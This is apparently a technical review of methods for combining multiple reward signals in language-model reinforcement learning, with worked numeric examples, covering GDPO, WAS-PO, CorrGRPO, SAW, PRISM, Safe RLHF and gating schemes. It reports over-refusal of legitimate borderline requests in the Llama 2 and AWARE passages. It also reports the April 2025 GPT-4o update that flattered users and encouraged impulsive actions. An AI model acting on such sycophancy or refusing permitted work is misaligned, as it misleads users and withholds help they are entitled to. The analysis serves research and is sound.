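GDPO puts all rewards on a common scale, but it still adds rewards that overlap. If developers include the same reward twice, it gets twice the weight. Olaleye and colleagues calculate the effect of partial overlap. Suppose two rewards have stated weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6. One can rewrite them as two uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. The plain sum gives these components weights of 1.11 and 0.79, so the second counts 71% as much as the first, rather than half as much as the stated weights imply.

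Their method, WAS-PO, removes the overlap before adding, a step known as whitening. Let $\hat{\mathbf A}$ be the list of a response's rewards after normalisation over the whole batch, $\Sigma$ the matrix of correlations between the rewards, and BN a final batch normalisation. The advantage is then

$$\hat A^{\text{WAS-PO}} = \mathrm{BN}\big(\mathbf w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}\hat{\mathbf A}\big).$$

The stated weights now apply to the uncorrelated components. In the example, the weights on the normalised rewards become 0.99 and 0.20, because the more heavily weighted reward already measures much of what the other one does.

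With a high enough correlation, the second weight becomes negative. For two rewards with weights $a > b > 0$, this happens when the correlation exceeds

$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the normalised rewards are 2.94 and −2.01, so training lowers the reward with the smaller weight.

Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen on school mathematics problems. The accuracy reward had a weight of 1, and correct answers that also used a required phrase earned a format reward of 0.3. The two rewards were nearly identical at first, and correct answers without the phrase received the largest advantages. Over 500 steps, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both ended at 0.86. The correlation between the rewards soon dropped below the threshold,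 but WAS-PO used a slowly updating average of past correlations, so the reversal continued while most of the damage occurred. Olaleye and colleagues advise against whitening a safety reward unless its final weight cannot go below zero.

The tool-calling results are mixed. Training reward is the weighted reward averaged over the whole run, and held-out accuracy comes from 500 new prompts.

| Rewards | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, WAS-PO |
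|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (7 runs) | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three (7 runs) | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four (3 runs, 2 for accuracy) | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three or four rewards, WAS-PO's training reward was about 4% higher, but the gain did not carry over to new prompts. Even the training gain may not come from whitening, because WAS-PO also normalises over the batch, while GDPO normalises within each prompt. A control with batch normalisation and no whitening was run only with two rewards, and it did slightly worse than WAS-PO. The correlations between rewards were also largely artificial, because every secondary reward was zero unless the accuracy reward was positive.

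Merging near-duplicate rewards, which Olaleye and colleagues also recommend, is a simpler answer to redundancy and carries no risk of reversing one of them.

### Covariance in the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, go back to adding first and change only the number that GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum includes every covariance between its parts. For two rewards it is

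$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1+R_2)=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

GRPO therefore makes smaller updates when rewards agree and larger ones when they oppose each other, which Hu and colleagues regard as useful. Their objection is that a reward with large numbers dominates the calculation. In their example, one of three rewards supplies 91% of the variance despite being only weakly correlated with the others. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation:

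$$A^{(j)}=\frac{\sum_k\big(R_k^{(j)}-\bar R_k\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_m \rho_{km}}+\varepsilon}.$$

CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's numerator, with any weights already included in the rewards. All of a prompt's advantages are therefore the GRPO advantages times one positive number, as the paper's appendix shows. This changes how much each prompt counts in the batch, but not the balance between rewards within a prompt. A reward with large numbers still dominates the sum, so the scale problem remains.

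CorrGRPO also does not restore the distinction that motivated GDPO. With totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, the correlations sum to 1, and the advantages are ±0.5. With totals of 0 and 2, two perfectly correlated rewards vary, the correlations sum to 4, whose square root is 2, and the advantages are again ±0.5. Treating the two cases the same is defensible if the second reward is redundant.

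A true conflict can make the formula unstable. Suppose two responses each win a different reward, and the rewards have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The rewards have a correlation of −1, so the correlations sum to zero and only $\varepsilon$ is left in the denominator. The numerators are ±0.3. If $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, the advantages are ±300,000, compared with ±0.71 under GRPO. With equal weights, the numerators are also zero, so the problem disappears.

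Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate over four benchmarks at every size, beating GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. On held-out LeetCode problems, the 7-billion-parameter model had a pass rate of 24.1% with CorrGRPO, 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO. But fewer of its programs ran without errors with CorrGRPO (80.7%) than with GRPO (85.5%), and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on LiveCodeBench with CorrGRPO than with GRPO.

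The agent experiments involve a trade-off between security and usefulness, because an agent can resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails by doing nothing. On one security benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 65% of ordinary tasks before training, 30% after GRPO training, and 60% after CorrGRPO training. On another benchmark, a combined measure of usefulness and security rose from 60% to 90% for a 3-billion-parameter model but fell slightly for Qwen3-8B.

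Some of the gains come from very few examples. The percentages of fully correct tool calls are consistent with a test of 71 scored examples, so CorrGRPO beats GRPO there by three examples for one model and by one example for each of the other two. The main tables don't report variation across training runs, and GDPO appears only in the coding comparison.

### Objectives learned at different speeds

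When He and colleagues trained on tool calling with GRPO, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward had barely begun to rise. Differences in a reward that has levelled off may be mostly noise, but with fixed weights they still count toward the combined reward.

In an example of this, four responses all score within about 0.03 of 1.0 on the first reward, and only one has begun to earn the second reward, with a score of 0.04. That response happens to score lower on the first reward, which cancels its progress on the second. GRPO therefore gives it an advantage of zero, and gives 1.63 to a response that scored higher on the first reward by chance. In a similar example, GDPO turns noise of 0.05 into a normalised score of 1.41, nearly as large as the 1.73 for the real signal.

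Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) recalculates the weights at every step from the coefficient of variation, which is a reward's standard deviation divided by its mean over the batch:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\delta}, \qquad \omega_k=\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l},$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With GRPO, $\omega_k$ multiplies the raw reward. With GDPO, it multiplies the normalised one, after scaling by the number of rewards. In the first example, the coefficients are about 0.02 and 1.73, so the second reward gets 99% of the weight.

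A high coefficient can mean that the model still has more to learn from a reward, or just that the average score is low. For a reward of 0 or 1 that a share $p$ of responses earn, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A safety reward that 99% of responses earn would get about 9% of the weight next to a helpfulness reward that half of them earn. This may be the wrong time to give safety so little weight, since the remaining failures are rare and possibly serious. A reward that the model can never learn to earn reliably would keep a high weight throughout training.

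The coefficient also depends on a reward's zero point, which is arbitrary for a learned reward model. Adding ten to every score would sharply cut that reward's weight under SAW. He et al. list this as a limitation. They had to shift the correctness reward, which can be negative, before calculating its coefficient, and they suggest other adjustments for learned reward models.

SAW raised accuracy on the tool-calling benchmark in all four comparisons, by 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points. These figures average four evaluations of each trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs, which makes a gain of 0.08 points impossible to interpret. On a summarisation task, the combined score for quality and conciseness rose from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO, although the same language-model judge supplied both the training rewards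 and the test scores.

SAW's saving in computation is much clearer. An earlier method that adjusts weights by comparing the objectives' gradients made each training step 159% to 189% slower. SAW made each step less than 3% slower and performed about as well or slightly better. All of these tests used two rewards.

### Do the stated weights keep their meaning?

Olaleye and colleagues show that, with the averages and standard deviations treated as fixed, GDPO follows a weighted sum of the raw rewards in which reward $k$ has weight $w_k/\sigma_k$ on each prompt. A similar calculation works for the other methods. The next table applies it to the fever scores, treating the fever prompt as the whole batch and assuming the developers asked for equal weights. The last column repeats the calculation with every helpfulness score multiplied by five, but still expresses the share in the original units.

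| Method | Weight on raw reward $k$ | Helpfulness share | Share after multiplying by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, CorrGRPO | $w_k$ | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| GDPO | $w_k/\sigma_k$ | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| WAS-PO | $(\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf w)_k/\sigma_k$ | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| SAW with GRPO | $w_k\,\sigma_k/\mu_k$ | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SAW with GDPO | $w_k/\mu_k$ | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Changing the units switches the winner from B to A under GRPO, CorrGRPO and SAW with GRPO, because it raises the helpfulness share above 0.625, where A overtakes B. SAW's coefficient does not depend on units, but with GRPO it multiplies a raw reward that does.

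When SAW runs on top of GDPO, the standard deviations roughly cancel. The resulting weight depends on how low a reward's average is and hardly at all on how much the reward varies, although variation was supposed to indicate a useful signal. Developers can multiply SAW's weights by their own priorities, but these don't determine the final balance on their own. In the four-response example with GRPO, a priority of ten to one for the first reward would become roughly one to nine.

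GRPO keeps the stated trade-off between raw reward points on every prompt, though dividing by the standard deviation still makes some prompts count more than others. GDPO sets the trade-off between standard deviations instead, so the trade-off between raw points differs from prompt to prompt and shifts as the policy changes. If all four responses to a prompt are almost equally safe, GDPO magnifies the tiny differences in safety.

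Whether weights should apply to raw scores or to standard deviations depends on where the scores come from. A developer who deliberately scored correctness from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1 may have meant correctness to dominate, and GDPO removes that emphasis unless the developer restores it in the weights. The scale of a learned reward model usually isn't a deliberate choice of this kind, so standard deviations are a better unit for its scores.

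### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that GDPO is still a form of reward weighting. It sums its normalised advantages, and conflicting goals still compete within a single update. The weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$ supports the claim that GDPO is a form of reward weighting.

Their alternative, PRISM, trains a "positive" policy $\pi_k^+$ for each reward and one "negative" policy $\pi^-$ that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. It then combines them:

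$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \frac{\prod_k \pi_k^+(y\mid x)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^-(y\mid x)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1.$$

The combined policy favours responses that are likely under the positive policies and unlikely under the negative policy. In practice, PRISM applies the formula one token at a time, adding and subtracting the models' scores for each possible next token. This is an approximation, because the formula describes whole responses.

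The derivation begins with a weighted sum of rewards, $\sum_k \alpha_k R_k$, minus a penalty for failing on any of them, so in the ideal case mixing policies gives the same result as mixing rewards. In the fever example, raising the best policy for helpfulness and the best policy for safety each to the power 0.5 and multiplying them gives B about 60% of the time and A about 22%, the same as training on the equally weighted rewards. Developers using PRISM still have to choose weights, but they can change them after training.

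It also doesn't fully separate the objectives during training. The policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. Each positive policy updates the shared parameters, so conflicting rewards can still pull those parameters in different directions. The negative policy updates only its own prefix.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GDPO and two versions of GRPO. On science questions, PRISM's overall score for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was 62.7, against 45.0 for the best alternative. Much of this gain came from following the required answer format. On the harder of the two tests, correct formatting was 81% with PRISM and 26% with GDPO, while accuracy was 33% and 28%. The reported gain of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B depends on an average given as 58.45, but its components average 47.62. With the corrected figure, the gain is about 2.6 points. The gain for the 3-billion-parameter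 Qwen model was 0.6 points.

On tool calling, PRISM beat GDPO by 1.3 points on one accuracy measure and trailed it by 0.2 points on another. It scored slightly higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness on all three sets of prompts, with average leads of 0.04 to 0.15 points. Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered tool-calling accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 points, so separation seems to help a little.

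Adjusting the weights after training worked. Raising any one of the three weights (correctness, format or reasoning length) from 0.25 to 0.55 gave the best result on the matching measure. With three rewards, however, the model has to process every token under four different prefixes, in training and in use.

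## When should one signal override the others?

Whether developers mix rewards, gradients or policies, a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. That is a problem for some objectives. If a response to the fever question gives a dose that could kill a child, it should get no reward for clarity. Developers can give one signal priority in at least four ways. A threshold gate switches to the safety score when a response looks unsafe. A constraint limits average harm, and training adjusts a penalty until the policy meets that limit. A learned gate is a small network that sets the weights for each prompt. A conditional reward gives credit for helpfulness only if the response is safe enough.

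The table applies each design to the fever responses, counting a safety score of at least 0.5 as safe. Only response A, which scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, is below that threshold. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Response | Threshold gate | Constraint, penalty 0.51 | Learned gate, safety weight 0.3 | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
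| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.40 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

A ranks first in two columns, third in one and last in one. All four designs assume that someone has chosen the right priority and that a rule or a model can detect when that priority applies.

### Llama 2's switch

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, gives the formula for a threshold gate. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness, $R_h$, and another for safety, $R_s$, both with scores between 0 and 1, and combined them for PPO as

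$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses and ignored the helpfulness model's score on those prompts. If the fever prompt had a tag, B would come first with 0.8, and D, which only advises seeing a doctor, would come second with 0.7. Without a tag, A clears the 0.15 threshold and comes first with 0.9.

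A pure safety score can do little to distinguish between two safe responses. Meta mixed 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training, which especially improved its accuracy on such pairs.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe ones. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would earn their full helpfulness score. False alarms are also likely to make up a larger share of the flags on ordinary prompts. In Meta's safety preference data, about 44% of responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold flagged about 5% of safe responses. At that rate, with only 1% of responses unsafe, roughly nine flags in ten would be false alarms. (The true figure is probably lower, since safe answers to ordinary questions should score well above the threshold.)

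The reward also jumps at the threshold. An untagged response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 earns 0.9 if its safety score is 0.151, but 0.149 if its safety score is 0.149. Meta converted these rewards to log-odds before rescaling them, and in log-odds the drop is from 2.20 to −1.74. Rewording a sentence could easily move a safety score by 0.002, so near the threshold an update may depend mostly on noise. The rule treats the two scales as interchangeable, too. An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 earns more than a safe but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.05, just as A ranks above D in the threshold column.

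In a separate test for over-refusal, Meta kept about 0.9 million helpfulness examples and raised the amount of safety data in steps from none to about 0.1 million examples. Average safety improved and average helpfulness stayed the same, but the model refused more legitimate requests. It refused only about 0.05% of the helpfulness test prompts this way, but far more of a set of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. An average helpfulness score can therefore miss an increase in over-refusal. The experiment varied only the data, so we can't tell how much the gate contributes to over-refusal.

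### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) maximises helpfulness subject to a safety constraint. Annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

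A limit needs a meaningful zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Dai and colleagues therefore train a cost model $C$ on the harm comparisons and add a term for the safety labels,

$$-\log\sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big),$$

where $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. This pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so the method limits the average instead:

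$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $J_R$ is the average helpfulness reward and $d$ is an adjustable margin. To solve this, they use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a penalty per unit of cost:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big].$$

Training alternates between updating the policy to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and updating $\lambda$, which rises if the average cost is over the limit and falls if it is under.

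In the fever example, let the cost be 0.5 minus the safety score, so A's cost is 0.2 and B's is −0.3. With no extra margin, equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty settles at about 0.51. The policy then gives A, the unsafe response, 58% of the time and B 37%. It still meets the constraint exactly, because B's negative cost offsets A's positive one. In real training, the average cost also covers different prompts, so very safe answers about cooking can offset harmful answers about medicines. This may help explain why Safe RLHF barely changed the share of harmless responses in Li and colleagues' comparison.

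Dai and colleagues' own results were much better. Over three rounds of training, the share of Alpaca-7B's test responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, its Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The later rounds also added new labels and prompts from red-teaming, where people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint.

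A more direct test compared the adjustable penalty with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. Fixed penalties of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more sacrificed one objective for the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4's judgements still favoured Safe RLHF. In the ideal case, a fixed penalty can match the constraint exactly. For example, training on the fever scores with a constant penalty of 0.51 gives the same 58% and 37%. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from finding a suitable penalty without a search, or from changing the penalty during training. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 would help distinguish these explanations.

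### When the multiplier is unstable

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text, and updates the multiplier by

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. For small steps, $\lambda$ changes by about $\alpha\lambda^2 J_C$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the average cost is 0.3 over the limit, a multiplier of 1 grows by 0.03 in one step and a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.0003. A penalty that has shrunk during a long safe period is therefore slow to return. One that is already large grows faster and faster for as long as the policy stays over the limit. Training estimates $J_C$ with a moving average, which delays the correction and makes overshooting more likely. Dividing the combined loss by $1+\lambda$ keeps the updates from becoming too large, but it doesn't change the balance between reward and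 cost.

The policy can also change abruptly when $\lambda$ changes slightly. Without a KL penalty, the best policy in the fever example always chooses A when $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and always chooses B when it is above, so $\lambda$ could keep moving back and forth around 0.6.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead. If a fixed penalty applies only to average cost above the limit, its exact size matters less. In the fever example without a KL penalty, any fixed penalty above 0.6 gives the same mix, 60% A and 40% B.

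*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. Its method, HC-RLHF, adds a high-confidence guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. This is closer to what the fever example needs, because B cannot cancel out A as easily. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates a response. Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the cost model. In Dai and colleagues' tests, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of responses as safe or unsafe.

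### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores a response on 19 qualities and combines them with weights from a small gating network:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,r_k(x,y), \qquad g_k(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_k g_k(x) = 1.$$

The weights depend on the prompt $x$ but not on the response. If we use only the two fever scores and set the safety weight to 0.3, A wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If the parent mentions that the child has liver disease, a good gate might raise the safety weight to 0.5, and B would win.

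For any one prompt, the combined reward is still a weighted sum, so a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh any safety problem, even when the gate gives safety some weight. The gate also learns its weights from preference pairs. If annotators usually chose the more detailed medical answer, the gate learns to favour detail, even if the developers intended a different priority.

### A gate that changes with the policy

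Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, apply a gate to a different conflict. Developers often fine-tune a finished model to imitate written answers in a new dataset, and this can weaken its safety training even when the data is harmless. Their method, AWARE, balances imitation against scores from a verifier, a language model with instructions to rate responses for safety or factual accuracy. The gate is a formula with fixed settings, but its value changes as the policy's responses change. For each prompt, AWARE takes four steps:

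1. Sample four responses from the policy and have the verifier score each one from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores, and from them a gate value $\beta$ between 0 and 1.
3. Give weight $1-\beta$ to imitating the written answer and weight $\beta$ to an update that favours the higher-scoring samples, as in GRPO.
4. If $\mu$ is below 0.3 and $\sigma$ is below 0.15, treat the policy as consistently unsafe on this prompt. Set $\beta$ to zero and replace the written answer with a refusal.

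The paper gives the gate as

$$\beta = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\big(1-\gamma e^{-\sigma}\big)\big(1-\mu^{\rho}\big)\Big), \qquad \gamma = 3, \quad \rho = 2.$$

This can't be the formula used for the paper's plots, which show positive values. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the first factor is never above −0.82 and the clipped result is always zero. Perhaps $\gamma$ belongs in the exponent, as $1-e^{-\gamma\sigma}$, which would fit its description as a setting for sensitivity to spread.

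Under that guess, the four fever responses have a mean safety score of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.19 and a gate value of 0.27. Response A has an advantage of −1.6, so the verifier's part of the update makes it less likely. If A is also the written answer in the dataset, the imitation part, which has a weight of 0.73, makes it more likely.

Bhatt and colleagues treat the spread $\sigma$ as uncertainty. It measures how much the policy's responses to one prompt differ in the eyes of one verifier, which is not the same as doubt about whether the verifier is right. If the verifier wrongly gives all four responses a high score, the spread is low, the gate closes and imitation continues. (The paper also reports a sampling temperature of zero. Applied to the policy, that would make all four responses identical, so it presumably refers to the verifier.)

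In the main safety test, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning on the general-purpose Alpaca dataset, Llama-3.2-1B responded harmfully to 92.5% of the requests in a safety benchmark. The best rival method reduced this to 52.3%. AWARE reduced it to 33.7%, with slightly better answer quality than ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting the harmful examples would probably not have been enough, since the rate was still 71.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. On clean data, the same rival did better than AWARE, with 18.5% against 22.3%. Fixed weights on the verifier's signal either left many responses harmful or destabilised training.

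Much of the improvement came from the refusal rule in step 4. The next table shows the effect of changing the rule's limits. The quality score comes from a language-model judge.

| Refuse if mean and spread are below | Harmful responses | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal rule | 65.2% | 75.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.10 | 42.7% | 75.2 |
| 0.3 and 0.15 | 33.7% | 75.2 |
| 0.6 and 0.30 | 5.8% | 52.1 |

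At the highest limits, the model began to refuse harmless questions. The useful range lies somewhere between the last two rows, and a developer using a different verifier would have to find the range again.

In a separate test with questions outside the model's knowledge, AWARE reduced the hallucination rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 31.2% after ordinary fine-tuning to 12.5%. Truthful answers rose from 36.7% to 50.3%. Refusals made up the rest and rose only from 32.1% to 37.2%, so the drop in hallucinations came mostly from more truthful answers.

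Bhatt and colleagues list the extra sampling and the dependence on the verifier as limitations. Replacing the main verifier, which classified 79% of safety examples correctly, with one that classified 65% correctly raised the harmful rate only from 33.7% to 37.3%. But the gate has another weakness when the dataset itself is harmful. Once the policy safely refuses a dangerous request, $\mu$ is high and $\beta$ is close to zero, so training goes back to imitating the dangerous answer. The refusal rule applies only after the policy has become consistently unsafe again. This may partly explain why a third of the responses remained harmful.

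### Rewards that count only on a condition

In the GDPO paper, Liu and colleagues also test a reward that counts only if another reward reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

In the fever example, each response gets its safety score, plus its helpfulness score if it scores at least 0.5 for safety. A scores 0.3 for safety, so it gets no credit for its dosing information, and its total of 0.3 puts it below even D.

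Liu and colleagues used the rule to stop DeepSeek-R1-7B from shortening its answers to math problems at the expense of accuracy. The model received the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above that of the original model, but the share of over-long responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose only to 53.3%, still below the original model, and over-long responses rose to 29.2%. Some increase in over-long responses is expected, because a wrong answer no longer gets a reward for being short.

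Cutting a reward to zero when a condition fails works only if $r_k$ can't be negative. Suppose a learned helpfulness model scores a safe but clumsy response at −2. If the response failed the safety condition, it would get 0 for helpfulness instead, and its total could be higher. Developers therefore need to shift the scores or choose a lower value for failure. Making one reward conditional on another also creates correlations between them, which led the whitening method WAS-PO to train against its own format reward.

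A softer version has no sharp threshold. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms each reward before adding them, using $\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference score. Suppose one response is 4 points above the reference on helpfulness and 4 below it on safety, while another is exactly at the reference on both. A plain sum makes them equal. After the transformation, the first scores −4.04 and the second −1.39, because a large lead adds almost nothing while a large shortfall still counts nearly in full. The paper describes the result as a logical AND, meaning that a response has to do well on both objectives. The developer still has to choose the reference scores.

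### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies differ in how much they reveal about combining rewards in released models. Meta published Llama 2's formula. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which affects how much each prompt counts. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gives no formula but lists signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like a response. OpenAI adds that the signals' relative weights shape the final model.

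The post explains an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that OpenAI began to release on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger.

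A new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose the primary reward puts an honest answer 0.3 ahead of a flattering one, and user ratings put the flattering one 0.5 ahead. If the weights sum to one, the flattering answer wins as soon as user ratings have a weight above 0.375. (OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

A gate or a limit on sycophancy could have prevented this only if OpenAI had been measuring sycophancy. The company's rules for model behaviour already discouraged it, but the offline tests were not broad or deep enough to detect it, and none of the evaluations required before release tracked it. In an A/B test, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were likely to share the new reward's bias.

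Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

Before the episode, safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. It has since committed to letting problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Human judgement can therefore override user ratings, provided that testers recognise the problem and someone acts on their reports.

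## Why does a combined reward raise some goals and lower others?

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Lu and Jiang study a similar problem under controlled conditions by training language models on combinations of simple rewards, most of them fixed rules. They find that some objectives often improve while others decline, which they call cross-objective interference.

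In the paper's definition, an objective suffers interference if its test score falls from its peak by more than random fluctuation and by more than 15% of the range it covered during training, while at least one other objective improves after that peak. An objective can therefore suffer interference and still finish well above its starting score. The paper uses 15% because that threshold separated its own results. Scores never fell by more than 11% of the range in training on accuracy alone, but fell by 23% to 45% in training on three rewards.

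### The covariance law

Take one prompt, and write $s(y)$ for a response's combined score. A training step raises the average score, while a KL penalty keeps the new policy $\pi^+$ close to the current policy $\pi$. The solution has the same form as the best policy under ordinary RLHF:

$$\pi^+(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^{\eta s}]},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1+\eta s$, so each response gains or loses probability according to how far its score is from the average score $\bar s$:

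$$\pi^+(y) \approx \pi(y)\big[1+\eta\,(s(y)-\bar s)\big].$$

Multiplying both sides by the reward for objective $m$ and adding up over all responses gives the change in that reward's average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[r_m]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_m] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s).$$

This is the covariance law. An objective improves if responses with high combined scores also tend to score highly on that objective. With many prompts, the average of their covariances decides the direction. For a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance splits into two parts:

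$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=\lambda_m\mathrm{Var}(r_m)+\sum_{j\ne m}\lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j).$$

The first part is never negative and grows with the objective's own weight and variance. The second part can be negative if other rewards favour different responses. Olaleye and colleagues apply the same algebra to GDPO and show that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other in the combined signal.

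Suppose the reward for an easy goal has variance 0.04, the reward for a hard goal has variance 0.01, and their covariance is −0.015. The table shows each reward's covariance with the weighted sum.

| Weight on the hard goal | Easy goal | Hard goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | −0.0025 |
| 0.6 | 0.0070 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| 0.8 | −0.0040 | 0.0050 |

At equal weights, a small step lowers the hard goal because the easy goal pulls it down more than the hard goal's own variation pushes it up. Both goals rise if the hard goal's weight is between 0.60 and about 0.73, for example 0.7. GDPO's normalisation would be equivalent to giving it a weight of about 0.67. With two rewards, a range of weights that raises both goals exists unless their correlation is exactly −1.

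Lu and Jiang also work through a case with only two responses, one good and one bad for objective $m$. If $p$ is the probability of the bad response, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})\,(s_{\text{good}}-s_{\text{bad}}).$$

The covariance is negative whenever the combined score is higher for the bad response than for the good one. Each step then adds $\eta(s_{\text{bad}}-s_{\text{good}})$ to the log-odds of the bad response, so the objective keeps falling.

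For example, suppose a policy produces only A and B from the fever table, half the time each, and safety has a weight of 0.2. A's combined score is 0.78 and B's is 0.64, so the covariance between safety and the combined score is −0.0175. With $\eta = 1$, the policy produces A 80% of the time after ten steps, and average safety has fallen from 0.55 to 0.40. After 40 steps it produces A more than 99% of the time, average safety is close to 0.30, and the covariance is only about −0.0003. So a covariance near zero can mean that an objective has already fallen almost as far as it can, because the policy has nearly stopped producing the responses that score higher on it.

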